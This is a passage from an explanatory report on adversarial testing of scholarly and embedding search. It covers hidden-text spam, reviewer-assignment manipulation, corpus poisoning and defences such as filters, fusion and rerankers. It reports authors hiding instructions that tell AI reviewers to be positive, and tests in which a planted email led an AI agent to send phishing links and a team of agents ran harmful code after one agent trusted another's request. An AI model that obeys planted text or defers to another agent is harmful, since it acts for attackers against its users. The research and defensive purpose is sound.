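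Kiepura and colleagues came closest to writing questions designed to break the systems. Their results show that conditions on author, journal and year cause errors, but each question in the first set combines three to nine conditions, so we can't tell from a wrong answer which one the system ignored. They added the conditions one at a time when writing the questions, so they could have found where each platform began to fail by running the search after each addition.

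An adversarial test is most useful when it changes one thing and keeps the rest constant. If a search finds a paper with one wording of a query but misses it with another, the change in wording is the likely cause. Such a test can't show how common the failure is, so developers also need tests that measure how often it happens.

### A worked test item

Yoo's example of the young stars can serve as the basis for a test of whether a search system takes account of a paper's method. The item has four parts:

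- the query, "ultraviolet spectroscopy of Herbig Ae/Be stars";
- the paper it should find, a study of these stars' ultraviolet spectra;
- a tempting wrong paper, an X-ray study of the same stars;
- a mirror query, "X-ray observations of Herbig Ae/Be stars", for which the X-ray study is right and the ultraviolet study wrong.

An astronomer should first read both papers in full. If the X-ray study also analyses ultraviolet spectra, it is a correct answer to both queries, so the tester has to choose another paper.

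The tester runs the mirror query because one of the papers may rank higher whatever the method, perhaps because its abstract is shorter. The table shows what the tester can conclude from each pair of results.

| Higher for the ultraviolet query | Higher for the X-ray query | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| ultraviolet study | X-ray study | The system takes account of the method for this pair of papers. |
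| X-ray study | X-ray study | Something else favours the X-ray study, and the method has too little effect to overcome it. |
| ultraviolet study | ultraviolet study | Something else favours the ultraviolet study, so its success on the first query means little. |
| X-ray study | ultraviolet study | The labels may be swapped, and the tester should check the item before blaming the system. |

If the ultraviolet study doesn't appear, the tester should search for its exact title. If that fails, the paper is probably missing from the collection, and a better embedding model wouldn't help. If the title search works but the paper is not among the candidates for the ultraviolet query, the first stage has failed. If the ultraviolet study is ahead of the X-ray study among the candidates but behind it in the final list, the reranker caused the error.

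Running BM25 on the same two abstracts can narrow the cause further. If BM25 ranks the ultraviolet study first and the embedding model doesn't, its abstract contains the right words but the vectors give them too little weight. If BM25 also fails, the abstract may use other terms, such as the telescope's name.

With access to the similarity scores, the tester can also measure how much the method matters. Suppose the scores are as follows.

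| Query | Ultraviolet study | X-ray study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet | 0.71 | 0.74 | −0.03 |
| X-ray | 0.66 | 0.78 | −0.12 |

If the two differences are g₁ and g₂, their average, b = (g₁ + g₂)/2, is the ultraviolet study's advantage regardless of the method. Half the gap between them, m = (g₁ − g₂)/2, is the effect of naming the method. The system ranks both pairs correctly only if b + m > 0 and b − m < 0, which means that m > |b|.

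Here b is −0.075 and m is 0.045. The model responds to the method, but the X-ray study's general advantage is larger. The tester should therefore look for the source of that advantage, such as a shorter abstract or an earlier mention of the stars' name. An m close to 0 would have meant that the model barely distinguishes the two methods.

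## Papers written to manipulate scholarly search and reviewer matching

Some authors write papers to suit the software that ranks them, usually to gain more readers or citations. At conferences that match submissions to reviewers by text, they may be trying to get a particular reviewer.

Journals can gain too, because journal rankings depend on citations. Beel and Gipp (2010), in *Academic search engine spam and Google Scholar's resilience against it*, report that two journals each accepted one of their papers and then asked them to cite more of that journal's articles. They withdrew both papers. They also expected ordinary spammers to put advertisements in copies of research papers.

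### Early spam in Google Scholar

Beel and Gipp tested Google Scholar with their own papers. Before submitting one to a conference, they added white words on a white background and more words in a layer behind the text. The conference accepted the paper, and IEEE, an engineering society, published it without anyone noticing the hidden words. About two months later, Google Scholar indexed the paper along with those words, so a search for them could return it.

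Beel and Gipp also generated six nonsense papers with a program called SciGen and posted them on a university website under the name of a fictitious researcher. Google Scholar did not index them at first. When they uploaded one to Academia.edu, a networking site for researchers, Google Scholar indexed both copies within two months, and the real article it cited rose in the rankings. A print-on-demand book of 14 more nonsense papers raised the citation counts of about a hundred articles.

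A group in Granada also manipulated Google Scholar, using six documents attributed to an invented author, each citing 129 of the group's papers. According to *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012), the citation rates of the group's youngest researchers grew sixfold.

These experiments provide little evidence about embedding search. Google Scholar mainly searches by keyword, so a hidden word helps by matching the same word in a query. A system that embeds only the title and abstract from a publisher's record would never process the hidden text.

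### Citations for sale

People also manipulate Google Scholar in practice. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu et al., 2024) searched 1.6 million profiles and found five authors whose citations had suddenly jumped. On average, 96% of these authors' citations in their best year were missing from Scopus, a database whose advisory board selects the journals, compared with 43% for similar authors. Of the 50 papers that cited these five authors most heavily, 18 referred to their work only in the bibliography and never in the text.

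Those patterns are suspicious but don't prove that anyone paid. One of the profiles led to a website selling citations, and Ibrahim and colleagues bought 50 for a researcher they had invented. The citations came from five papers, four of them in the same journal. Those papers also cited other authors in identical batches, presumably for other customers.

Richardson (2025) found a WhatsApp advertisement offering a package of Google Scholar citations for $300. The ad linked to the profile of an apparent client, whose citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024.

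People who buy citations probably want a higher citation count more than a better place in search results, since employers look at the count. An embedding model doesn't use citation counts, so bought citations affect embedding search only where a service combines similarity with citations.

### Choosing reviewers by changing a paper's words

Large machine-learning conferences receive over 10,000 submissions, so they rely heavily on software to find reviewers. The software compares each submission with each reviewer's own papers. Some conferences also let reviewers bid on the submissions they want to review.

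Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023), in *No more Reviewer #2*, attacked Autobid, an open-source version of a widely used matching system. Autobid uses a topic model, not neural embeddings. The model ignores word order and estimates how much of a text belongs to each of a set of topics, which it has learned from the words in a collection of papers. If Γ(x) is the list of topic shares for a submission x, and Aᵣ is the combined text of reviewer r's papers, the reviewer's score is

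b(r, x) = Γ(Aᵣ) · Γ(x)

The software then chooses the assignment with the highest total score, within limits on each reviewer's workload.

Suppose the topics are malware and cryptography, and a submission has topic shares of (0.8, 0.2). Reviewer R, with shares of (0.9, 0.1), scores 0.74, and reviewer S, with (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.50. If adding words about cryptography moves the submission to (0.4, 0.6), R drops to 0.42 and S, still at 0.50, ranks above R.

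With more reviewers, a word that attracts one may also attract rivals who work on similar subjects. The attack therefore looks for words that are typical of the chosen reviewer but not of those ranked nearby. It can add or remove words in several ways:

- In the visible text, it adds real references, substitutes synonyms, makes common spelling mistakes and inserts sentences written by a language model.
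- In the encoding, it replaces letters with lookalike characters, so that the software no longer recognises a word.
- In the PDF file, it attaches invisible alternative text to a word, which the software reads in place of the printed one.

These changes have side effects. For example, adding a reference also adds its authors' names and every word of its title. The program therefore recounts the words after each batch of changes and continues from there.

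Eisenhofer and colleagues simulated reviewer assignment for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, using its 165 reviewers and 32 of its accepted papers and assigning five reviewers to each paper. They tried to add reviewers ranked sixth to tenth for a paper and to remove reviewers ranked in the top five. With full access to the system and no limit on hidden text, they succeeded in 99.7% of attempts. Adding a reviewer took about 700 word changes (9% of the average paper), and removing one took about 1,000 (13%).

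The attack worked less often when it could change only the visible text. When limited to 30 added references, 25 synonyms, 20 spelling mistakes and about ten words placed by the language model, it succeeded for 41% of targets, all of which needed at most 1,000 word changes. With limits four times as high, it succeeded for 67%.

An attacker can also succeed without access to the system. Conferences publish the names of their reviewers, so the attacker can collect the reviewers' papers and train a substitute topic model on them. Topic models trained on the same papers can differ considerably, so Eisenhofer and colleagues optimised each submission against eight substitutes at once. This got a chosen reviewer assigned up to 90% of the time and removed one up to 81% of the time. The attacker didn't need the same papers that the real system had used. The success rate was 78.0% when all the papers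 were the same and 82.8% when none were.

But using eight substitutes instead of one raised the median number of word changes from 1,990 to 7,556, about the length of an average paper. Nobody could make that many changes to the visible text, and these tests relied on hidden text. When Eisenhofer and colleagues had the software read the printed page with character recognition, hidden text and lookalike letters stopped working. Reading a paper this way took 56 seconds instead of 0.14. The 90% figure therefore applies only to conferences that take the text directly from the file.

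In a test of whether people notice the other changes, 21 security researchers each reviewed one paper and then said how likely it was that someone had manipulated it. One of the 12 who read altered papers was suspicious, compared with two of the nine who read unaltered ones. The sample is small, but spelling mistakes and unnecessary references are common enough in honest papers that an author could easily deny adding them deliberately.

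### Collusion through embeddings

Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, attacked SPECTER, an embedding model that many of the main machine-learning conferences use to match reviewers with submissions. SPECTER, the predecessor of the SPECTER2 model in Yoo's test, turns each paper's title and abstract into a vector. A reviewer's score for a submission is either the mean or the maximum cosine similarity between the submission's vector and those of the reviewer's past papers.

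In this attack, an author and a reviewer work together. Many conferences let reviewers choose which of their own papers the matching software considers. If the reviewer's three papers have cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 with the author's submission, the mean is 0.6. Removing the last two papers raises it to 0.9.

With GPT-4's help, the author then adds to the abstract a sentence of background on the subject of the reviewer's remaining paper, followed by up to ten of that paper's keywords. The keywords can raise the similarity even when their meaning changes. In one example, "manifold", a mathematical term in the reviewer's paper, was used in the abstract to mean "greatly".

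Hsieh and colleagues tested this on 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. The table shows how often the reviewer reached the top of the similarity ranking for the friend's paper.

| Reviewer's original rank | Reached first place | Reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 98% |
| 101 | 74% | 93% |
| 501 | 60% | 83% |
| 1001 | 48% | 67% |

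OpenReview, the platform that runs many of these conferences, sets the similarity to zero for reviewers ranked below 100th, so a reviewer ranked 101st would be very unlikely to get the paper without manipulation. Deleting papers from the reviewer's profile, without changing the abstract, moved such a reviewer into the top five 41% of the time. When a person supervised the edits to keep the abstract sensible, 23 of 25 attempts reached the top five. A top-five rank makes an assignment likely but not certain, because workloads, conflicts of interest and bids also affect assignments.

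Colluders have an easier task than most attackers on search systems, because SPECTER's weights are public and colluders already know the text they have to match. They can't see who else will review that year, but an attack's results on the previous year's published list of reviewers were a good guide to its results on the actual one.

The attack on SPECTER used a sentence and ten keywords, far less text than the hundreds of words needed against the topic model. This doesn't prove that embeddings are easier to fool, because SPECTER reads only the title and abstract, where ten words matter more, and the reviewer was helping.

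In a further experiment, 58 researchers wrote short reviews of papers with either a manipulated abstract or one that GPT-4 had only paraphrased. They judged the abstract inconsistent with the paper in 24.2% of reviews of manipulated papers and 6.3% of the others. No reviewer suspected cheating, though, and colluders who checked their edits would probably introduce fewer inconsistencies than the automated edits did.

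### Known collusion and what conferences have changed

Collusion among reviewers is well documented, but by methods other than writing papers to manipulate matching. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers who created fraudulent reviewer profiles to influence the evaluation of papers. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) studies posts that recruit strangers to exchange favours as reviewers. In its simulation, teaming up with one partner raises a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%.

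*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that some authors have also hidden instructions in real submissions telling AI reviewers to be positive, which most conferences now punish by rejecting the paper. There appears to be no public case of an author editing an abstract to fool an embedding model. That is weak evidence that nobody does it, because such an edit would be hard to tell from clumsy writing.

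Before the work on SPECTER, defences focused on dishonest bids. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, abolished bidding, which makes reviewer assignments depend more on text similarity. Hsieh and colleagues reported their results to the conference platform, which has since added safeguards. They say a major AI conference, which they don't name, has used these safeguards.

Some conferences now assign reviewers partly at random. Xu, Fang and colleagues describe how NeurIPS introduced this in 2024, with settings that kept the matches close to the best available. AAAI, which runs another large AI conference, adopted a randomised method for 2026, citing manipulative bids and the growing number of papers. In the second phase of its assignment, it also based 30% of the content score on subject areas instead of text similarity.

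*A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026) explains the principle behind such methods. Instead of always choosing the highest score, they maximise

Σ s · f(p)

where s is a reviewer's score for a paper, p is the probability of assigning that reviewer, and f rises steeply at first and then flattens. The first few units of probability are worth most, so it pays to spread them over several good reviewers. Suppose f is the square root and two reviewers, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, compete for one place. The best probabilities are then 56% and 44%. A colluder who had reached 0.9 would get the paper a little over half the time instead of always.

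### Barriers to planting a paper

Laboratory tests of planted passages let the attacker add any text to the collection. A scholarly database requires at least a title, an author and some way in, but the checks vary. Ibrahim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 papers by their invented researcher and tried to upload them to four sites that Google Scholar indexes:

- arXiv, a preprint server, requires an email address from a research institution or an endorsement, so they could not register.
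- Authorea and OSF accepted the papers after two days. Authorea deleted them two weeks later, but Google Scholar went on counting their citations.
- ResearchGate accepted them instantly.

The invented researcher ended up with 380 citations and ranked 36th in the world on Google Scholar for research on fake news.

Fake papers also get into databases that accept only journal articles, though less easily. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate of more than 400,000 published papers from suspected paper mills, businesses that fabricate papers for paying customers. The publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers after buying a rival, Hindawi.

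A determined attacker could therefore probably get a few papers into most databases, and GASLITE's results suggest that a few may be enough to manipulate search results. Disguising the trigger is harder, because an editor would notice gibberish in an abstract. Hiding it in the PDF would help only if the database embeds text from the file.

Hsieh and colleagues' readable edits would get past an editor more easily, but they targeted one known paper under a public model. An author looking for readers has to guess what strangers will search for, often on a service that keeps its model private and may use a reranker. Text tuned to one model usually does poorly on others, and a journal abstract is hard to change after publication.

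Beel and Gipp add that researchers aren't anonymous, so being caught could ruin a career. That should deter people from publishing gibberish under their own names, but it is less of a deterrent to people who invent an author or mention a popular subject that their paper barely covers. Legitimate advice can also encourage authors to write for search engines. In 2010, the publisher SAGE was already telling authors to repeat three or four key phrases in their abstracts.

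Probably the easiest way to manipulate a screened database that uses embeddings is to give a genuine paper an abstract that claims more than the paper supports, because the paper itself would pass the checks. How much this would raise the paper's ranking in a live academic search is unknown.

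## How search systems are repaired after such tests

A repair should make a search system harder to mislead without making its results worse for ordinary users. Studies of attacks usually concentrate on the first aim, and some test a repair only against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

### Filtering out nonsense

A service can reject meaningless queries before it searches. One off-the-shelf detector, a small neural network that recognises gibberish, caught all of Gupta and colleagues' strings, though they did not try to make strings that evade it. The detector rejected few natural queries, but the ones tested came from safety benchmarks, not from scholars. It might be more likely to reject a query made of gene names and abbreviations. A service could limit the harm from such mistakes by sending flagged queries to keyword search instead of refusing them.

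For planted passages, the usual filter is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where P is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish often scores in the thousands, so the filter rejects passages above a threshold.

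Because perplexity is an average, a short trigger can have little effect on it in a long text. Suppose a passage has 190 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, and 10 trigger tokens, each with a probability of 1/10,000. Its perplexity is only about 27.

Chang and colleagues found that their planted texts had higher perplexity than clean documents, but that repeating the text brought its perplexity below that of clean documents without weakening the attack. Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model can predict later copies from the first. If one copy has a perplexity of 1,000 and the model gives each token in the later copies a probability of 1/2, four copies together have a perplexity of about 9. A filter that scored each sentence separately might catch both tricks, but it would probably also reject more genuine text.

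Other attacks produce more natural text from the start. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas, 2025) describes one that alters the vectors a retriever gives to the tokens of a real document. One network shifts these vectors slightly and another turns them back into words, so that the wording changes but the document's embedding hardly does. The new words tend to fit together, probably because each vector carries information about its neighbours. The result still makes little sense, and GPT-4o-mini judged that 94% to 99% of the passages did not answer the query.

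The table compares these continuous-space passages with HotFlip's in attacks on SimLM, an open retriever.

| Test set | Perplexity, HotFlip | Perplexity, continuous-space | In top ten, HotFlip | In top ten, continuous-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (TREC 2019) | 6,033 | 189 | 68.2% | 43.4% |
| Natural Questions | 8,022 | 231 | 77.3% | 49.0% |
| Quora | 59,469 | 462 | 52.7% | 32.0% |
| Finance (FiQA) | 6,072 | 159 | 58.0% | 37.0% |

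On Quora, a perplexity filter easily picked out HotFlip's passages but could barely separate the continuous-space passages from real documents. But the continuous-space passages also reached the top ten less often than HotFlip's on all six test sets. A filter that attackers can evade may still be worth having, because evading it makes their attacks less successful.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also got GASLITE passages past a perplexity filter, by making the program favour fluent triggers.

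### Long vectors, reworded queries and masked words

To stop attacks that rely on long vectors, Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that rejects any passage whose vector is longer than every genuine one. On Contriever-MS, the filter caught the normal GASLITE passages. They then added a penalty for long vectors to GASLITE, and the new passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries despite the filter, compared with about 0% for older attacks.

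Ben-Tov and Sharif count this as an evasion but note that shorter vectors make the attack less successful. The drop in success is large. Without a filter, ten GASLITE passages reached the top ten for 99.9% of queries on the same model. The filter also does little harm to ordinary users, since it removes no passage that was in the collection when the developers set the threshold. It can't help a model that uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on vector length.

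Chang and colleagues tested two defences besides perplexity. One rewords the user's query before searching, in case the attacker prepared for a particular wording. On most datasets, this reduced the attack's success by less than 10%. When they optimised each trigger for several wordings at once, the attack was as successful as it had been without the defence, and sometimes more so.

The other defence masks random tokens in a text to try to delete the trigger. It had little effect because a few surviving trigger tokens are often enough for the attack to work. Masking only the suspicious tokens would be hard because many look ordinary, such as "business", the most common trigger token on the finance questions.

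They judged all three defences insufficient because any initial benefit disappeared once the attacker adapted. That is the right standard for a determined attacker, but a less careful one may not adapt, so rewording queries could still stop a few attacks. It could also change what an ordinary user asked for.

### Combining embeddings with keywords

A passage optimised to match a query's embedding may share few words with the query, so BM25 may rank it low. Reciprocal rank fusion takes advantage of this. It runs both searches, ignores their scores and gives each document

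1/(60 + embedding rank) + 1/(60 + BM25 rank)

The table shows four invented cases.

| Document | Embedding rank | BM25 rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage without the query's words | 1 | 1,000 | 0.017 |
| Real paper that uses the query's words | 5 | 5 | 0.031 |
| Real paper that uses synonyms | 2 | 900 | 0.017 |
| Planted passage with the query copied in | 1 | 1 | 0.033 |

A document in 55th place or better on both lists ranks above one that is first on one list and 1,000th on the other. But fusion penalises papers that use synonyms for the query's words, just as it penalises the planted passage, and finding those papers is the main reason to use embeddings. How much this harms results depends on the queries. When Karpukhin and colleagues added BM25 scores to their embedding scores, results improved on SQuAD and became slightly worse on Natural Questions.

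An attacker who knows the query can defeat fusion by copying its words. With common settings for BM25 (k₁ = 1.2) and a document of average length, a word that occurs three times counts 1.57 times as much as a word that occurs once. A planted passage that repeats the whole query can therefore outscore a paper that uses each word once. If the passage ranks first by embedding, ninth place in BM25 is enough to beat the real paper in the table.

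Chang and colleagues created passages that combined an optimised trigger with a copy of the query. These passages should be able to rank high on both lists, but the researchers did not test them against fusion.

An attacker who knows only the subject can include likely search terms. Some triggers contain such terms even if the attacker doesn't add them. One that GASLITE made for Harry Potter queries includes "wizard" and "Radcliffe". The attacker's passage may therefore rank higher in BM25 than the assumed 1,000th.

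Combining BM25 rankings with embedding rankings should do little against meaningless queries. BM25 would find few or no matches for a string of one- and two-character fragments, so the embedding search would determine most of the combined ranking.

### Matching token by token

ColBERT, the late-interaction model with a vector for every token, finds the document token that best matches each query token and adds up those matches:

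s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Suppose a query has two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A relevant paper has tokens with the same two vectors, while every token in a planted passage has the vector (0.71, 0.71). If a model averaged the token vectors, both texts would have a cosine of 1.00 with the query. Under ColBERT's formula, the paper scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the planted passage scores 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42, because the passage's tokens only partly match each query token.

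Gupta and colleagues built new strings against ColBERTv2, a later version of ColBERT, so this was a fair test of an attacker who knows about the repair. On SciFact, the real query's top result stayed first for 11.3% of the strings with ColBERTv2, compared with 53.0% with BGE-base. The difference was smaller on NFCorpus, at 18.9% with ColBERTv2 and 30.3% with BGE-base.

On ordinary queries, ColBERTv2 ranked a relevant document first slightly less often than BGE-base on SciFact (54.3% against 60.0%) and NFCorpus (47.1% against 48.3%). It did much worse on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant (61.8% against 93.6%). The two models were also trained differently, so token-level matching may not account for all of these differences.

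Matching queries and passages token by token, as ColBERTv2 does, is probably a poor defence against copied queries, because a copied word can give a query token a nearly perfect match. It may not help against the continuous-space attack either. When Li, Lupart and colleagues tried passages made for SimLM on other models, the passages usually succeeded more often against ColBERTv2 than against Karpukhin and colleagues' single-vector retriever.

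In that comparison, however, a success meant only that a planted passage outranked the lowest-ranked relevant document, which is easy when a query has many relevant documents. In the attack on SimLM itself, passages made by adding random noise met this standard for 73.5% of the TREC 2019 queries, which have about 95 relevant documents each, but reached the top ten for only 2.3%.

### Adding a reranker

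Gupta and colleagues tested how well a reranker blocks their strings by having two cross-encoders reorder the first 100 results from two embedding models. The table shows how often an ordinary query put a relevant result first, and how often a string kept the real query's top result first.

| Test set | Embedding model | Ordinary queries, before | Ordinary queries, after | Strings, before | Strings, after |
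|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BGE-base | 60.0% | 59.3% | 53.0% | 2.7% |
| NFCorpus | BGE-base | 48.3% | 44.3% | 30.3% | 2.5% |
| CLINC150 | BGE-base | 93.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% | 1.8% |
| SciFact | BGE-M3 | 51.0% | 61.7% | 44.7% | 0.7% |
| NFCorpus | BGE-M3 | 45.5% | 43.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| CLINC150 | BGE-M3 | 92.6% | 71.0% | 88.2% | 14.0% |

In all six repairs, the rerankers stopped most of the strings, but their effect on ordinary queries ranged from a gain of 10.7 percentage points to a loss of 34.8. A developer who tested only the attack would have judged all six successful. The large losses on CLINC150 may have occurred because the candidates there are intents, while these rerankers are mainly meant for judging passages.

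This test was also easier than the one with ColBERTv2 because Gupta and colleagues built the strings against the embedding model alone. An attacker who could run the reranker might optimise strings against both models, and Song and colleagues' collisions show that strings can fool a reranker.

Tamber and Lin's results suggest that a reranker can make matters worse when the attacker copies the query into a passage. Perplexity filters may also miss such passages, since a copied question followed by ordinary prose is easy to predict.

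### Retraining on failed queries

When a search system fails on a readable question, developers can turn the question into a training example, with the right paper as the positive and the wrong paper that outranked it as a hard negative. For the ultraviolet query in the test item on young stars, the right study scored 0.71 and the X-ray study scored 0.74. With τ = 20, the contrastive loss for this pair is 1.04. If the negative were an unrelated paper scoring 0.30, the loss would be only 0.0003, so training on that pair would change almost nothing.

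Training on this query alone could fix its ranking but break another. Suppose the model learned to score the ultraviolet study 0.15 higher for every query about these stars. The study would rank first for the ultraviolet query, by 0.86 to 0.74, but it would also rank first for the X-ray query, by 0.81 to 0.78, which the system used to get right. Including the mirror query in the training data discourages this, because favouring one paper on both queries lowers the loss on one query and raises it on the other. Both losses fall only if the model responds more strongly to the method.

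Some evidence suggests that training with difficult negatives helps. Reimers and Gurevych's model improved greatly on real text after training with passages that BM25 had wrongly ranked high. Li, Lupart and colleagues made one nonsense passage for each of 7,000 training pairs and fine-tuned SimLM with these passages as negatives. Their attack's success rate fell by a relative average of 7.9%, which would take a rate of 41.7% to about 38%. Average nDCG@10 on ordinary searches rose by 0.002. They call the experiment preliminary and report no comparison with a model that had the same extra training without the nonsense passages.

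Training can also improve a model's results on the test but do little for other queries. Weller and colleagues' model did well on LIMIT only after training on the test questions, so a developer who retested it only on those questions would have thought the problem was solved.

The evidence of harm to ordinary queries is less direct. Li and colleagues found that the reasoning models were worse at other searches, but those models were not trained on adversarial queries. A training set full of unusual failures could still have a similar effect. Mixing the failures with a much larger sample of ordinary queries should reduce the risk.

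Changing the model's design does not reliably fix the problem either. In many retrievers based on language models, each token can use information only from the tokens before it. Li and colleagues let tokens use information from the whole text, but robustness did not consistently improve.

### Rewriting queries and reading the candidates

Query rewriting suits failures in which the user states a condition that the database can check. In the nine-platform study, Google Scholar's results improved greatly when a language model turned authors, journals and years into filters. For complex or open-ended questions, rewriting has helped some systems and harmed others. A cautious design would search with both the original and the rewritten query and rerank the combined results, so that a bad rewrite can't remove good results that the original query found.

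Search agents can read the first results and search again. This should help most when a language model would recognise the right paper but the first query doesn't retrieve it. But the agents tested on ScholarCatalyst never found about half of the papers that researchers credited.

An agent that reads candidate documents also reads any text an attacker has planted among them. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a planted email led a single GPT-4o agent to send phishing links to all of the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of trials. The same agent ran harmful code in only 2% to 4% of trials, but a team of agents did so in up to 80%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted a request from another agent and never saw the email. A literature search agent doesn't need to send emails or run code, so its developers can remove those abilities.

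### A repair cycle

Developers should begin by finding out which part of the system failed.

| Finding | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| The right paper isn't in the collection. | Add the paper. |
| The system ignored an author, journal or date. | Turn the condition into a filter. |
| The paper isn't among the candidates, but some query vector would retrieve it. | Retrain the query encoder or rewrite the query. |
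| No query vector would retrieve it. | Change the document vectors or store several per document. |
| The paper is among the candidates but low in the final list. | Retrain or replace the reranker. |
| A planted passage outranks it. | Remove the passage, then test filters, fusion and a reranker. |
| A meaningless query retrieves real results. | Add a gibberish detector or a reranker. |

After these tests, engineers should change one part of the search system at a time. If they introduce a new encoder and a new reranker together, they can't tell which one helped, or whether one is offsetting damage done by the other.

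Before retraining, the developers should set aside some of the failures for testing, preferably whole kinds of failure. For example, if the training data covers ultraviolet and X-ray studies, a test on randomised trials and case reports gives better evidence that the model has learned to distinguish methods than a test on more ultraviolet and X-ray studies. Results on the failed queries also tend to improve after any retraining, because the testers chose those queries for failing on the old version. To allow for this, the developers can retrain a second copy on the same amount of ordinary data and compare the two.

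Testers need to rebuild optimised attacks for each new version of the system. Strings made for one model rarely work on another, so old strings may fail on a retrained model that is just as vulnerable to new ones. The testers should give the attack program access to the repaired system, including any filter or reranker, and let it run at least as long as before.

The developers should also run the old and new versions on the same sample of normal traffic. Suppose 30 of 1,000 queries improve and 50 get worse. If the change had no overall effect, each of those 80 queries would be equally likely to go either way, and the two counts would typically differ by about √80, or 9. The actual difference of 20 is more than twice that, so the repair has probably done harm. The developers should also break the results down by kind of query, since Li and colleagues point out that a simple average across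 datasets can mislead when the datasets differ in size and difficulty.

If the repair passes, the developers keep the old failures as regression tests and run them on every later version to check that solved problems have not come back. Good results on these tests are weak evidence that the system can handle new problems, especially if the queries were also in the training data. The developers also need to review the expected answers occasionally, because a paper published since the test was written may answer the query better than the one marked as right.
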